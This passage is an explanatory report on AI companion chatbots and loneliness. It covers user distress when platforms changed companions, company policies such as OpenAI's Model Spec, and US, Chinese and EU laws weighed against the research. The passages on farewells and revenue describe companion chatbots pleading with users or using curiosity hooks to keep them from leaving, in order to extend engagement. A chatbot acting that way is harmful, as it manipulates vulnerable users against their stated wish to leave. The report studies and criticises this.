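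When a typical change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 1 post in 100 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1 in 100 would have done so afterward. The 11.5% estimate is uncertain, because its interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%.

Users seem to do better when companies help them with the transition, for example by letting them export old conversations, giving them temporary access to the previous model, or offering refunds. When companies gave no such help, the immediate change in the odds of lonely posts was 49% worse than when they gave some, although the interval is very wide (7% to 108%). Companies offered help with only 8 of the 30 changes and gave adequate notice of only 10.

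These are changes in what forum users discussed, not diagnoses. The software could mistake discussion of a news story for personal distress. Character.AI's restrictions for minors, for example, followed a teenager's suicide, which users would naturally mention. The list also leans towards platform changes that had already upset people, because Do and colleagues generally included a change only if it had drawn a documented negative reaction or cut off users' access completely.

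They recommend that companies explain in advance what will change, for whom and when, and provide export tools and temporary access to the old version where possible. They found no immediate benefit from giving notice in their own data, but they cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning reduced feelings of loss, especially among more attached users.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes designing AI companions' endings to direct users towards other people. No major platform had deliberately designed an ending when the paper appeared, and its proposals still need testing.

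A bankrupt company can't easily keep its servers running, and keeping an old model available may also preserve any flaws it had. Exported conversations also have limits. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) cites research in which users doubted that a companion moved elsewhere was still the same one.

Companies made half of the 30 changes for safety or legal compliance. A change meant to protect users therefore needs a transition plan as much as any other.

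### What providers have done

Character.AI made the most drastic change. In October 2025 it said in a statement, reported by Fortune (2025), that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It would first limit them to two hours a day, then lower that limit over the following weeks. The company also promised a new age-checking system and other activities, such as making videos and stories with its characters.

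Futurism reported that the company's post cited questions from regulators and news reports but didn't mention the lawsuits against it. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about whether the age checks would work. The gradual limit gave teenagers about four weeks to adjust, which is better than a sudden cut-off, but some users still found the loss very distressing. It is still unknown whether those teenagers then spent more time with friends or moved to another chatbot, which is the more important question.

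OpenAI has mostly tried to change how its models reply. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for model behaviour, forbids any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In one example, a user is thinking of dropping all his friends. The recommended reply sympathises, warns that he might end up lonelier, and asks whether he has told them how he feels. OpenAI rejects a reply that invites him to rely on the chatbot instead.

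OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17, such as encouraging offline relationships. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the rules around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

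Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The January 2026 version of the constitution allows Claude to support someone who relies on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

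Both companies' policies fit the evidence fairly well, but they only describe what the companies intend. To show that the policies work, the companies would have to study lonely users for months.

### One app, two users

Margaret and Tom are invented users of the same app. Margaret is 82 and can't leave her flat, and her husband died in March. Tom is 19, lives in a student residence, and is so afraid of embarrassing himself that he eats in his room.

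Suppose that an hour with the companion gives Margaret or Tom 1 point of relief, and an hour with other people gives them 3. The companion then does more good than harm as long as each hour with it displaces less than 20 minutes of human company. Margaret loses about 2 minutes of phone calls for every hour she uses it, so she gains a net 0.9 points. Tom would otherwise have spent half of that hour with his flatmates, so he loses a net 0.5 points, even though he enjoys the conversation as much as she does.

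| | Margaret | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits | None, including at night | A stopping time that he chose earlier |
| Contact to encourage | Regular calls, home visits, asking her daughter over | Small steps, such as breakfast with one flatmate |
| Good sign | Less lonely, with as many calls and visits as before | More time with people, perhaps less with the app |
| Main danger | Relatives visit less because she "has company" | Chatting becomes a way to avoid people |

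Regular phone calls could help Margaret, as they helped the housebound Texans, but telling her to join a club would be useless and rather cruel. For Tom, the companion could borrow from the Swedish course for social anxiety, which gave people exercises in facing situations they feared. It could rehearse a conversation with him for ten minutes and then encourage him to go and have it.

Both should get plain goodbyes, honest answers and plenty of notice before any change. Notice matters especially for Margaret, who has already lost her husband this year and may have nobody to tell about losing the companion.

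The app needs some way to tell them apart. Age is a poor guide, since some 82-year-olds have busy social lives and some students have no friends at all. Guessing from private conversations would be intrusive and often wrong. It would be better to ask new users whether they can get out, whom they see and what they want from the app, and to ask again every few months. Tom could say he is housebound to avoid the breakfast suggestions, but respecting users probably means accepting their answers.

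This reasoning depends on how much company each of them would otherwise have, which nobody has measured well in companion users. A trial that randomly assigned people of both kinds to one of the two designs could show that the differences matter less than they seem to here.

### Paternalism and revenue

An adult may prefer an evening with a chatbot to dinner with his cousins, and it isn't obvious why a software company should try to change his mind. The October 2026 Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". It says the model should help users reflect, but shouldn't treat its guess about what they might eventually choose as a choice they have already made.

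This objection is strong against fixed limits for adults, but it has little force against plain goodbyes, because a user who says he is leaving has already told the app what he wants, and a manipulative reply ignores that. Suggestions about friends fall in between. They are reasonable for a user who says he is lonely and wants more company, as long as he can turn them off, but they make little sense for someone who opened the app to role-play with a fictional character.

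The need for revenue may be a bigger obstacle to better design than disagreement over principles. Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, all of which tend to increase with longer use. The goodbye experiments suggest that manipulation doesn't always drive customers away, because the most effective reply, the curiosity hook, didn't make people more inclined to quit.

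But companies would probably lose little by giving up the hook. In the experiment, it added about 82 seconds after a farewell, and only 11.5% of Flourish's conversations and 23.2% of Cleverbot's included a farewell. If the effect is the same outside the experiment, the hook adds an average of 9 to 19 seconds per conversation.

The more serious conflict arises when a companion succeeds in helping Tom make friends and he cancels his subscription, because the company then loses a customer. Unlike advertising, a flat subscription doesn't earn the company more for each extra minute he spends on the app, but it still rewards keeping him subscribed. Flourish, which produced no manipulative farewells, is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. That fits the idea that incentives matter, but one app isn't enough to establish it.

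OpenAI commits in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) to optimising for users' benefit instead of revenue or time on the site that doesn't help them. Outsiders can't check this from the chatbot's replies alone. They would need to know which results decide whether OpenAI releases a new version, and whether it has ever rejected one that kept people talking longer but left them lonelier.

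## What do the laws on AI companions require, and does the evidence support them?

Governments have begun to require some of the design choices that companies have so far made voluntarily. Their laws deal mostly with suicide, sexual content and the manipulation of children. Loneliness and lost friendships feature more in politicians' speeches than in the laws' requirements. When New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul warned that young people who turned to AI for friendship might be at risk of "poor social development" (WSHU, 2025). But the law mainly requires companies to remind users that they aren't talking to a person and to respond when users mention suicide or self-harm.

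### Twelve states, several definitions

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the laws in New York, California and Hawaii as already in effect. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

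All twelve require providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services. Washington also forbids chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, adult or child. All of these states except New York and Rhode Island had added duties towards minors by then, and New York did so in October.

The laws differ a good deal in which products they cover:

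| Law | What makes a chatbot a companion | Does it cover general chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue | Often not |
| California, 2025 and 2026 | Can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations | Probably some |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Simulates human conversation | Mostly yes |
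| New York, 2026 | Generates ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language | Yes, with narrow exceptions |

New York's older definition (New York State Senate, *Section 1700*, 2025) applies only to systems that do all three things in the table, so a company might avoid it just by removing the unprompted questions. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, whatever the company built it for. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that California's definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

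California's approach fits the research better. Many people use ChatGPT as a companion, and the best evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from the French trial and the ChatGPT trial, which both tested general tools. A law limited to apps sold as companions would not cover those tools.

### California's two laws

California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires providers to tell adults that a chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them that they are talking to an AI. At least every three hours, it must repeat this and remind them to take a break.

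From July 2027, providers must tell the state each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The report can include only that number and the company's procedures, so it won't show how many users the company has. Five thousand referrals could come from a million users or from fifty thousand. The number could rise because more users were in distress or because the software got better at detecting distress.

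The governor signed a second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires providers either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027, the default settings for users under 18 must:

- limit them to one hour per session and two hours per day across the company's companion chatbots
- turn off push notifications
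- turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with somewhat looser rules from age 16.

Only a parent can change these settings. Providers must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a provider must assess its risks to children. Independent audits are due by 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. This delay probably covers the makers of many specialist companion apps, the products most clearly built around attachment.

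SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California would apparently have no rule requiring break reminders for teenagers.

### New York's twelve banned features

New York's first law covers adults as well as children. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a reminder at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and another at least every three hours. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) also requires the companion to have a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services.

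The second law, S9051, goes much further for children. Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines twelve "unsafe" features, which fall roughly into three groups:

- **Seeming to be a person.** The chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, present output as its own opinion or emotional appeal, or deceive minors about being a machine.
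- **Building attachment.** It may not flatter the user, ask unprompted questions about feelings, use personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago, or pursue engagement at the expense of its safety guardrails. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.
- **Dangerous content.** It may not promote self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encourage secrecy or isolation, or produce sexually explicit material.

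The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

Read literally, the law covers ordinary tutoring. "I think your second paragraph is stronger" presents an opinion as the chatbot's own, and "I'm your maths tutor" implies a professional relationship. The law exempts research and technical tools only if they can't discuss anything else. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council opposed an earlier version, arguing in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. The attorney general could reduce this problem with clear regulations.

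The ban on memory also rules out one of the more promising designs, a chatbot that encourages users to contact people they've mentioned before. If a lonely 16-year-old mentions a cousin on Tuesday, the chatbot can't suggest on Sunday that he call her. It can only tell him to see more people. California's default has the same drawback unless a parent turns memory on.

Both states would stop a chatbot from telling a child "Please don't leave, I need you!" It is less clear whether they would stop "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept adults in the farewell experiment chatting for more than twice as long. That line may be legal in New York because it contains no emotional appeal, but California's rule against discouraging breaks might cover it.

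### Congress, regulators and the courts

Much less has happened at the federal level. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills and several federal ones by August 2026. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced one of the federal bills, the CHATBOT Act, in April. It would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

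In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluated the safety of chatbots acting as companions. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Such lawsuits could change how companies behave before any court rules, but they concern serious harm to particular people and are poorly suited to dealing with a small loss of contact spread over millions of users.

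### China and the European Union

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services came into force on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating, and that provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Just Security, Article 8 forbids providers from catering to users so excessively that it causes dependence or damages their real relationships. Unlike most American rules, this rule applies to adults as well as children.

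Providers must also remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need parental consent before offering other human-like services to children under 14. They must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, make major changes, or reach either a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers users' ages and how long they use the service, but has no separate category for emotional dependence.

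The first large effect of China's rules was that Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down user-built personas around the deadline, after giving about ten days' notice. Some users lost personas modelled on dead relatives, or companions they had come to see as lovers. Judging by the Reddit posts that Do and colleagues analysed, such withdrawals can distress users, so the rules may have caused some of the harm they were meant to prevent. Smaller apps kept running, so users could also move to services with weaker safeguards.

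The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI companions through general rules. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, when this distorts people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Making someone feel guilty enough to stay half a minute longer would probably not meet that test, though years of such pressure might. The Act as adopted also requires providers, from August 2026, to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

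### Matching the rules to the evidence

Legislators have mostly acted before researchers tested the measures. The evidence is strongest for some of the narrowest rules:

| Provision | Harm it addresses | Evidence that it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the user is talking to an AI | Deception, perhaps dependence | They correct a false belief. An AI label slightly reduces closeness, but strong attachments form without any such belief. |
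| Break reminders and time limits | Excessive use | No trial in a companion app. Heavy use goes with worse outcomes, but the heaviest ChatGPT users gained no more from stopping. |
| Referral to crisis services | Suicide and self-harm | The loneliness trials did not test it. |
| Ban on pleading with users to stay | Manipulation | A randomised experiment in adults found that pleas delay leaving. Effects on loneliness are unknown. |
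| Ban on claiming feelings | Deception and attachment | No trial has compared otherwise identical companions with and without such claims. |
| Limits on memory | Attachment and misuse of private information | No trial. Memory may also help a companion encourage contact with particular people. |
| Ban on friendly or romantic personas for minors | Attachment and displacement | Warm replies relieve adults' momentary loneliness. There are no comparable trials in minors. |
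| Age checks | Children's exposure to all of these | No trial of whether they improve children's wellbeing. |
| China's ban on damaging real relationships | Displacement | Two trials suggest that AI use modestly reduces contact. Nobody has tested the ban. |

A rule can be reasonable without trials to support it. Few people would accept a randomised trial that sent sexually explicit messages to 13-year-olds. Trials are also bad at detecting rare but serious harms. If researchers followed 1,000 users and none attempted suicide, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would be thousands of people on an app with millions of users. There is therefore a good case for a duty to refer suicidal users to help, even though the loneliness trials provide no evidence about it.

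### Do reminders reduce dependence?

Reminders that a companion is an AI seem unlikely to reduce dependence much, because even very attached users mostly doubt that their companion has feelings. Some people may even find the reminders reassuring. In the bookshop experiment, thinking that a message came from an AI eased the fear of being judged.

The notices are still worth having, because they are very easy to provide and some users may be confused. But a legislator who wants to prevent dependence shouldn't rely on a notice to do so.

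The three-hour interval is also a strange choice, because someone who chats with a companion for two hours every evening, or 14 hours a week, may never see a reminder. Participants in the French trial became lonelier even though they were asked to have only one personal conversation a day. If that finding is right, even California's two-hour daily limit would still allow much of the harmful use. Teenagers can also get around that limit by using chatbots from several companies.

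Researchers could settle this with an inexpensive experiment, since the laws set only minimum requirements and providers can go beyond them. A provider could randomly assign users to receive either the required notice or a more frequent or more specific one, then compare the groups' loneliness and time spent with other people after three months. A message such as "You planned to ring your brother tonight" might help more than repeated reminders that the chatbot is software.

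### Should children have stricter rules?

The trials of companions and loneliness enrolled adults, including university students. Most evidence on teenagers comes from surveys like Gallup's, which can't show whether AI makes them lonely. In its analysis of a related bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that no one knows the full effects of people, especially children, turning to AI in place of human connection.

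Supporters of strict rules argue that children shouldn't have to wait for the answer. Tech Oversight Project (2026) reported that more than 20 organisations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners had endorsed S9051. Governor Hochul cited the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old boy from California who had confided in ChatGPT before taking his own life (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*). She says minors will no longer have access to chatbots "that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

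Another argument for precaution doesn't depend on extreme cases. Teenagers are still learning to make friends, disagree with them and make up afterwards. If an AI companion replaces some of that practice, the harm could last well into adulthood. Most young people in Gallup's survey had a strong in-person friendship, which a companion could also displace.

Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, accepts that children need protection but opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and legal time limits. Ambrose wants Congress to require device makers to offer an optional "child flag". A parent would set it once, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Chatbot companies wouldn't have to collect face scans or identity documents, and families could choose their own limits through parental controls.

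This objection has force because an age check affects everyone. Suppose an app has a million users in one state, 5% of them minors, and its check identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. The app would restrict 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults, while 5,000 minors would get the adult version. More than half of the people restricted would be adults, including some lonely people who want a companion that remembers them. Adults restricted by mistake could try a second method, which New York's law requires companies to offer, but a person who struggles with technology may give up first.

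The New York restrictions also apply to anyone whose age hasn't been checked, according to the governor's office. An adult who chooses not to prove her age would therefore get a chatbot that can't use what she told it about her husband the day before.

Ambrose's flag protects only children whose parents set it, and the children most at risk may have parents who are absent, overworked or unaware of the app. California has adopted something in between. Operating systems collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to apps. When the age bracket is missing, as it often is in a web browser, providers must use a stricter method.

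The case against a total ban on companions for minors is stronger than the case against narrower rules. In 2025, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, because he thought it could effectively ban young people from using the technology. He wrote in his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, that the state could not prepare young people for widespread AI by keeping them away from it. A ban could also take momentary relief from a teenager with nobody else to talk to, or push him towards an app that ignores the law.

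Precaution therefore justifies some rules better than others. A child loses almost nothing if a chatbot can't beg her to stay, tell her to keep secrets from her parents or talk to her about sex, but she may lose something useful if it can't remember her worries about school. A cautious legislator could reasonably ban those three behaviors and let parents decide about memory, as California does.

Because the laws start on different dates, researchers could survey teenagers in New York and California before January 2027, then compare how their loneliness and contact with friends change until California's rules begin in July. Economists used the same method to study remote work. But suppose one teenager in five regularly uses a companion, the law leads half of those users to stop, and each becomes 0.1 SD less lonely. The average teenager's loneliness would fall by only 0.01 SD, and researchers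 would need roughly 157,000 teenagers in each state for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need far fewer if they recruited only existing companion users. Even then, companies might apply New York's rules nationwide, which would leave no unaffected group for comparison.

### Does any law protect adults' friendships?

Of these laws, only China's explicitly requires providers to avoid damaging adults' real relationships. American law protects adults from some deception and requires crisis referrals for them, but a Just Security article found no US statute like China's general rule against inducing dependence. The article calls for federal law to treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age.

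Article 8 addresses the right problem but would be hard to enforce. A provider can see that a man chats for three hours a night, but not whether he used to spend those hours with friends or watching television, so hours of use are a poor proxy for lost contact. The average effect estimated in the Character.AI panel was also far too small to identify in any one person. Companies that can't tell whether they are complying may remove the feature for everyone, as Doubao and Qwen did.

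Small average effects and respect for adults' choices both count against strict limits on adult use. Two lighter rules would be easier to defend. One would extend to adults the ban on chatbots pleading with users to stay. The other would require companies to give users notice and a way to export their conversations before withdrawing or substantially changing a companion. Neither of California's laws requires such notice or exports. S9051 doesn't either, and it gives companies only nine weeks to change how their chatbots treat teenagers, some of whom will be attached to the chatbots.

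### Requiring companies to measure social outcomes

A regulator can't tell from crisis referrals or hours of use whether an app leaves people lonelier. It could require large providers to survey a random sample of current and former users about loneliness and contact with other people.

Publishing average scores would be misleading. An app for housebound people might have lonelier users than an app for students and still help its users more. A company could also improve its average by discouraging lonely people from signing up. The rule should therefore require companies to randomly assign users to different versions of the same app and compare the results. For example, they could compare versions with and without memory, or with and without suggestions to contact friends.

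This would be practical for a large app. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per version in each group, so separate results for minors, adults living alone and other adults would require 9,600 completed surveys. If one person in four responded, the company would have to invite 38,400 people, or about 4% of users on an app with a million. Minors would need extra safeguards, and outside researchers should hold the answers.

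The people who answer may differ from those who don't, and companies would have an incentive to test only harmless changes. A regulator could choose some of the comparisons itself and require companies to publish every result.

California's Adam's Law already requires providers to evaluate listed harms to children, and auditors to document how companies tested their safeguards. The list covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and discrimination. A teenager who gradually stops seeing her friends might not suffer any of these as the law defines them. Adding loss of contact with other people to the list would require companies to evaluate it, at least among children.
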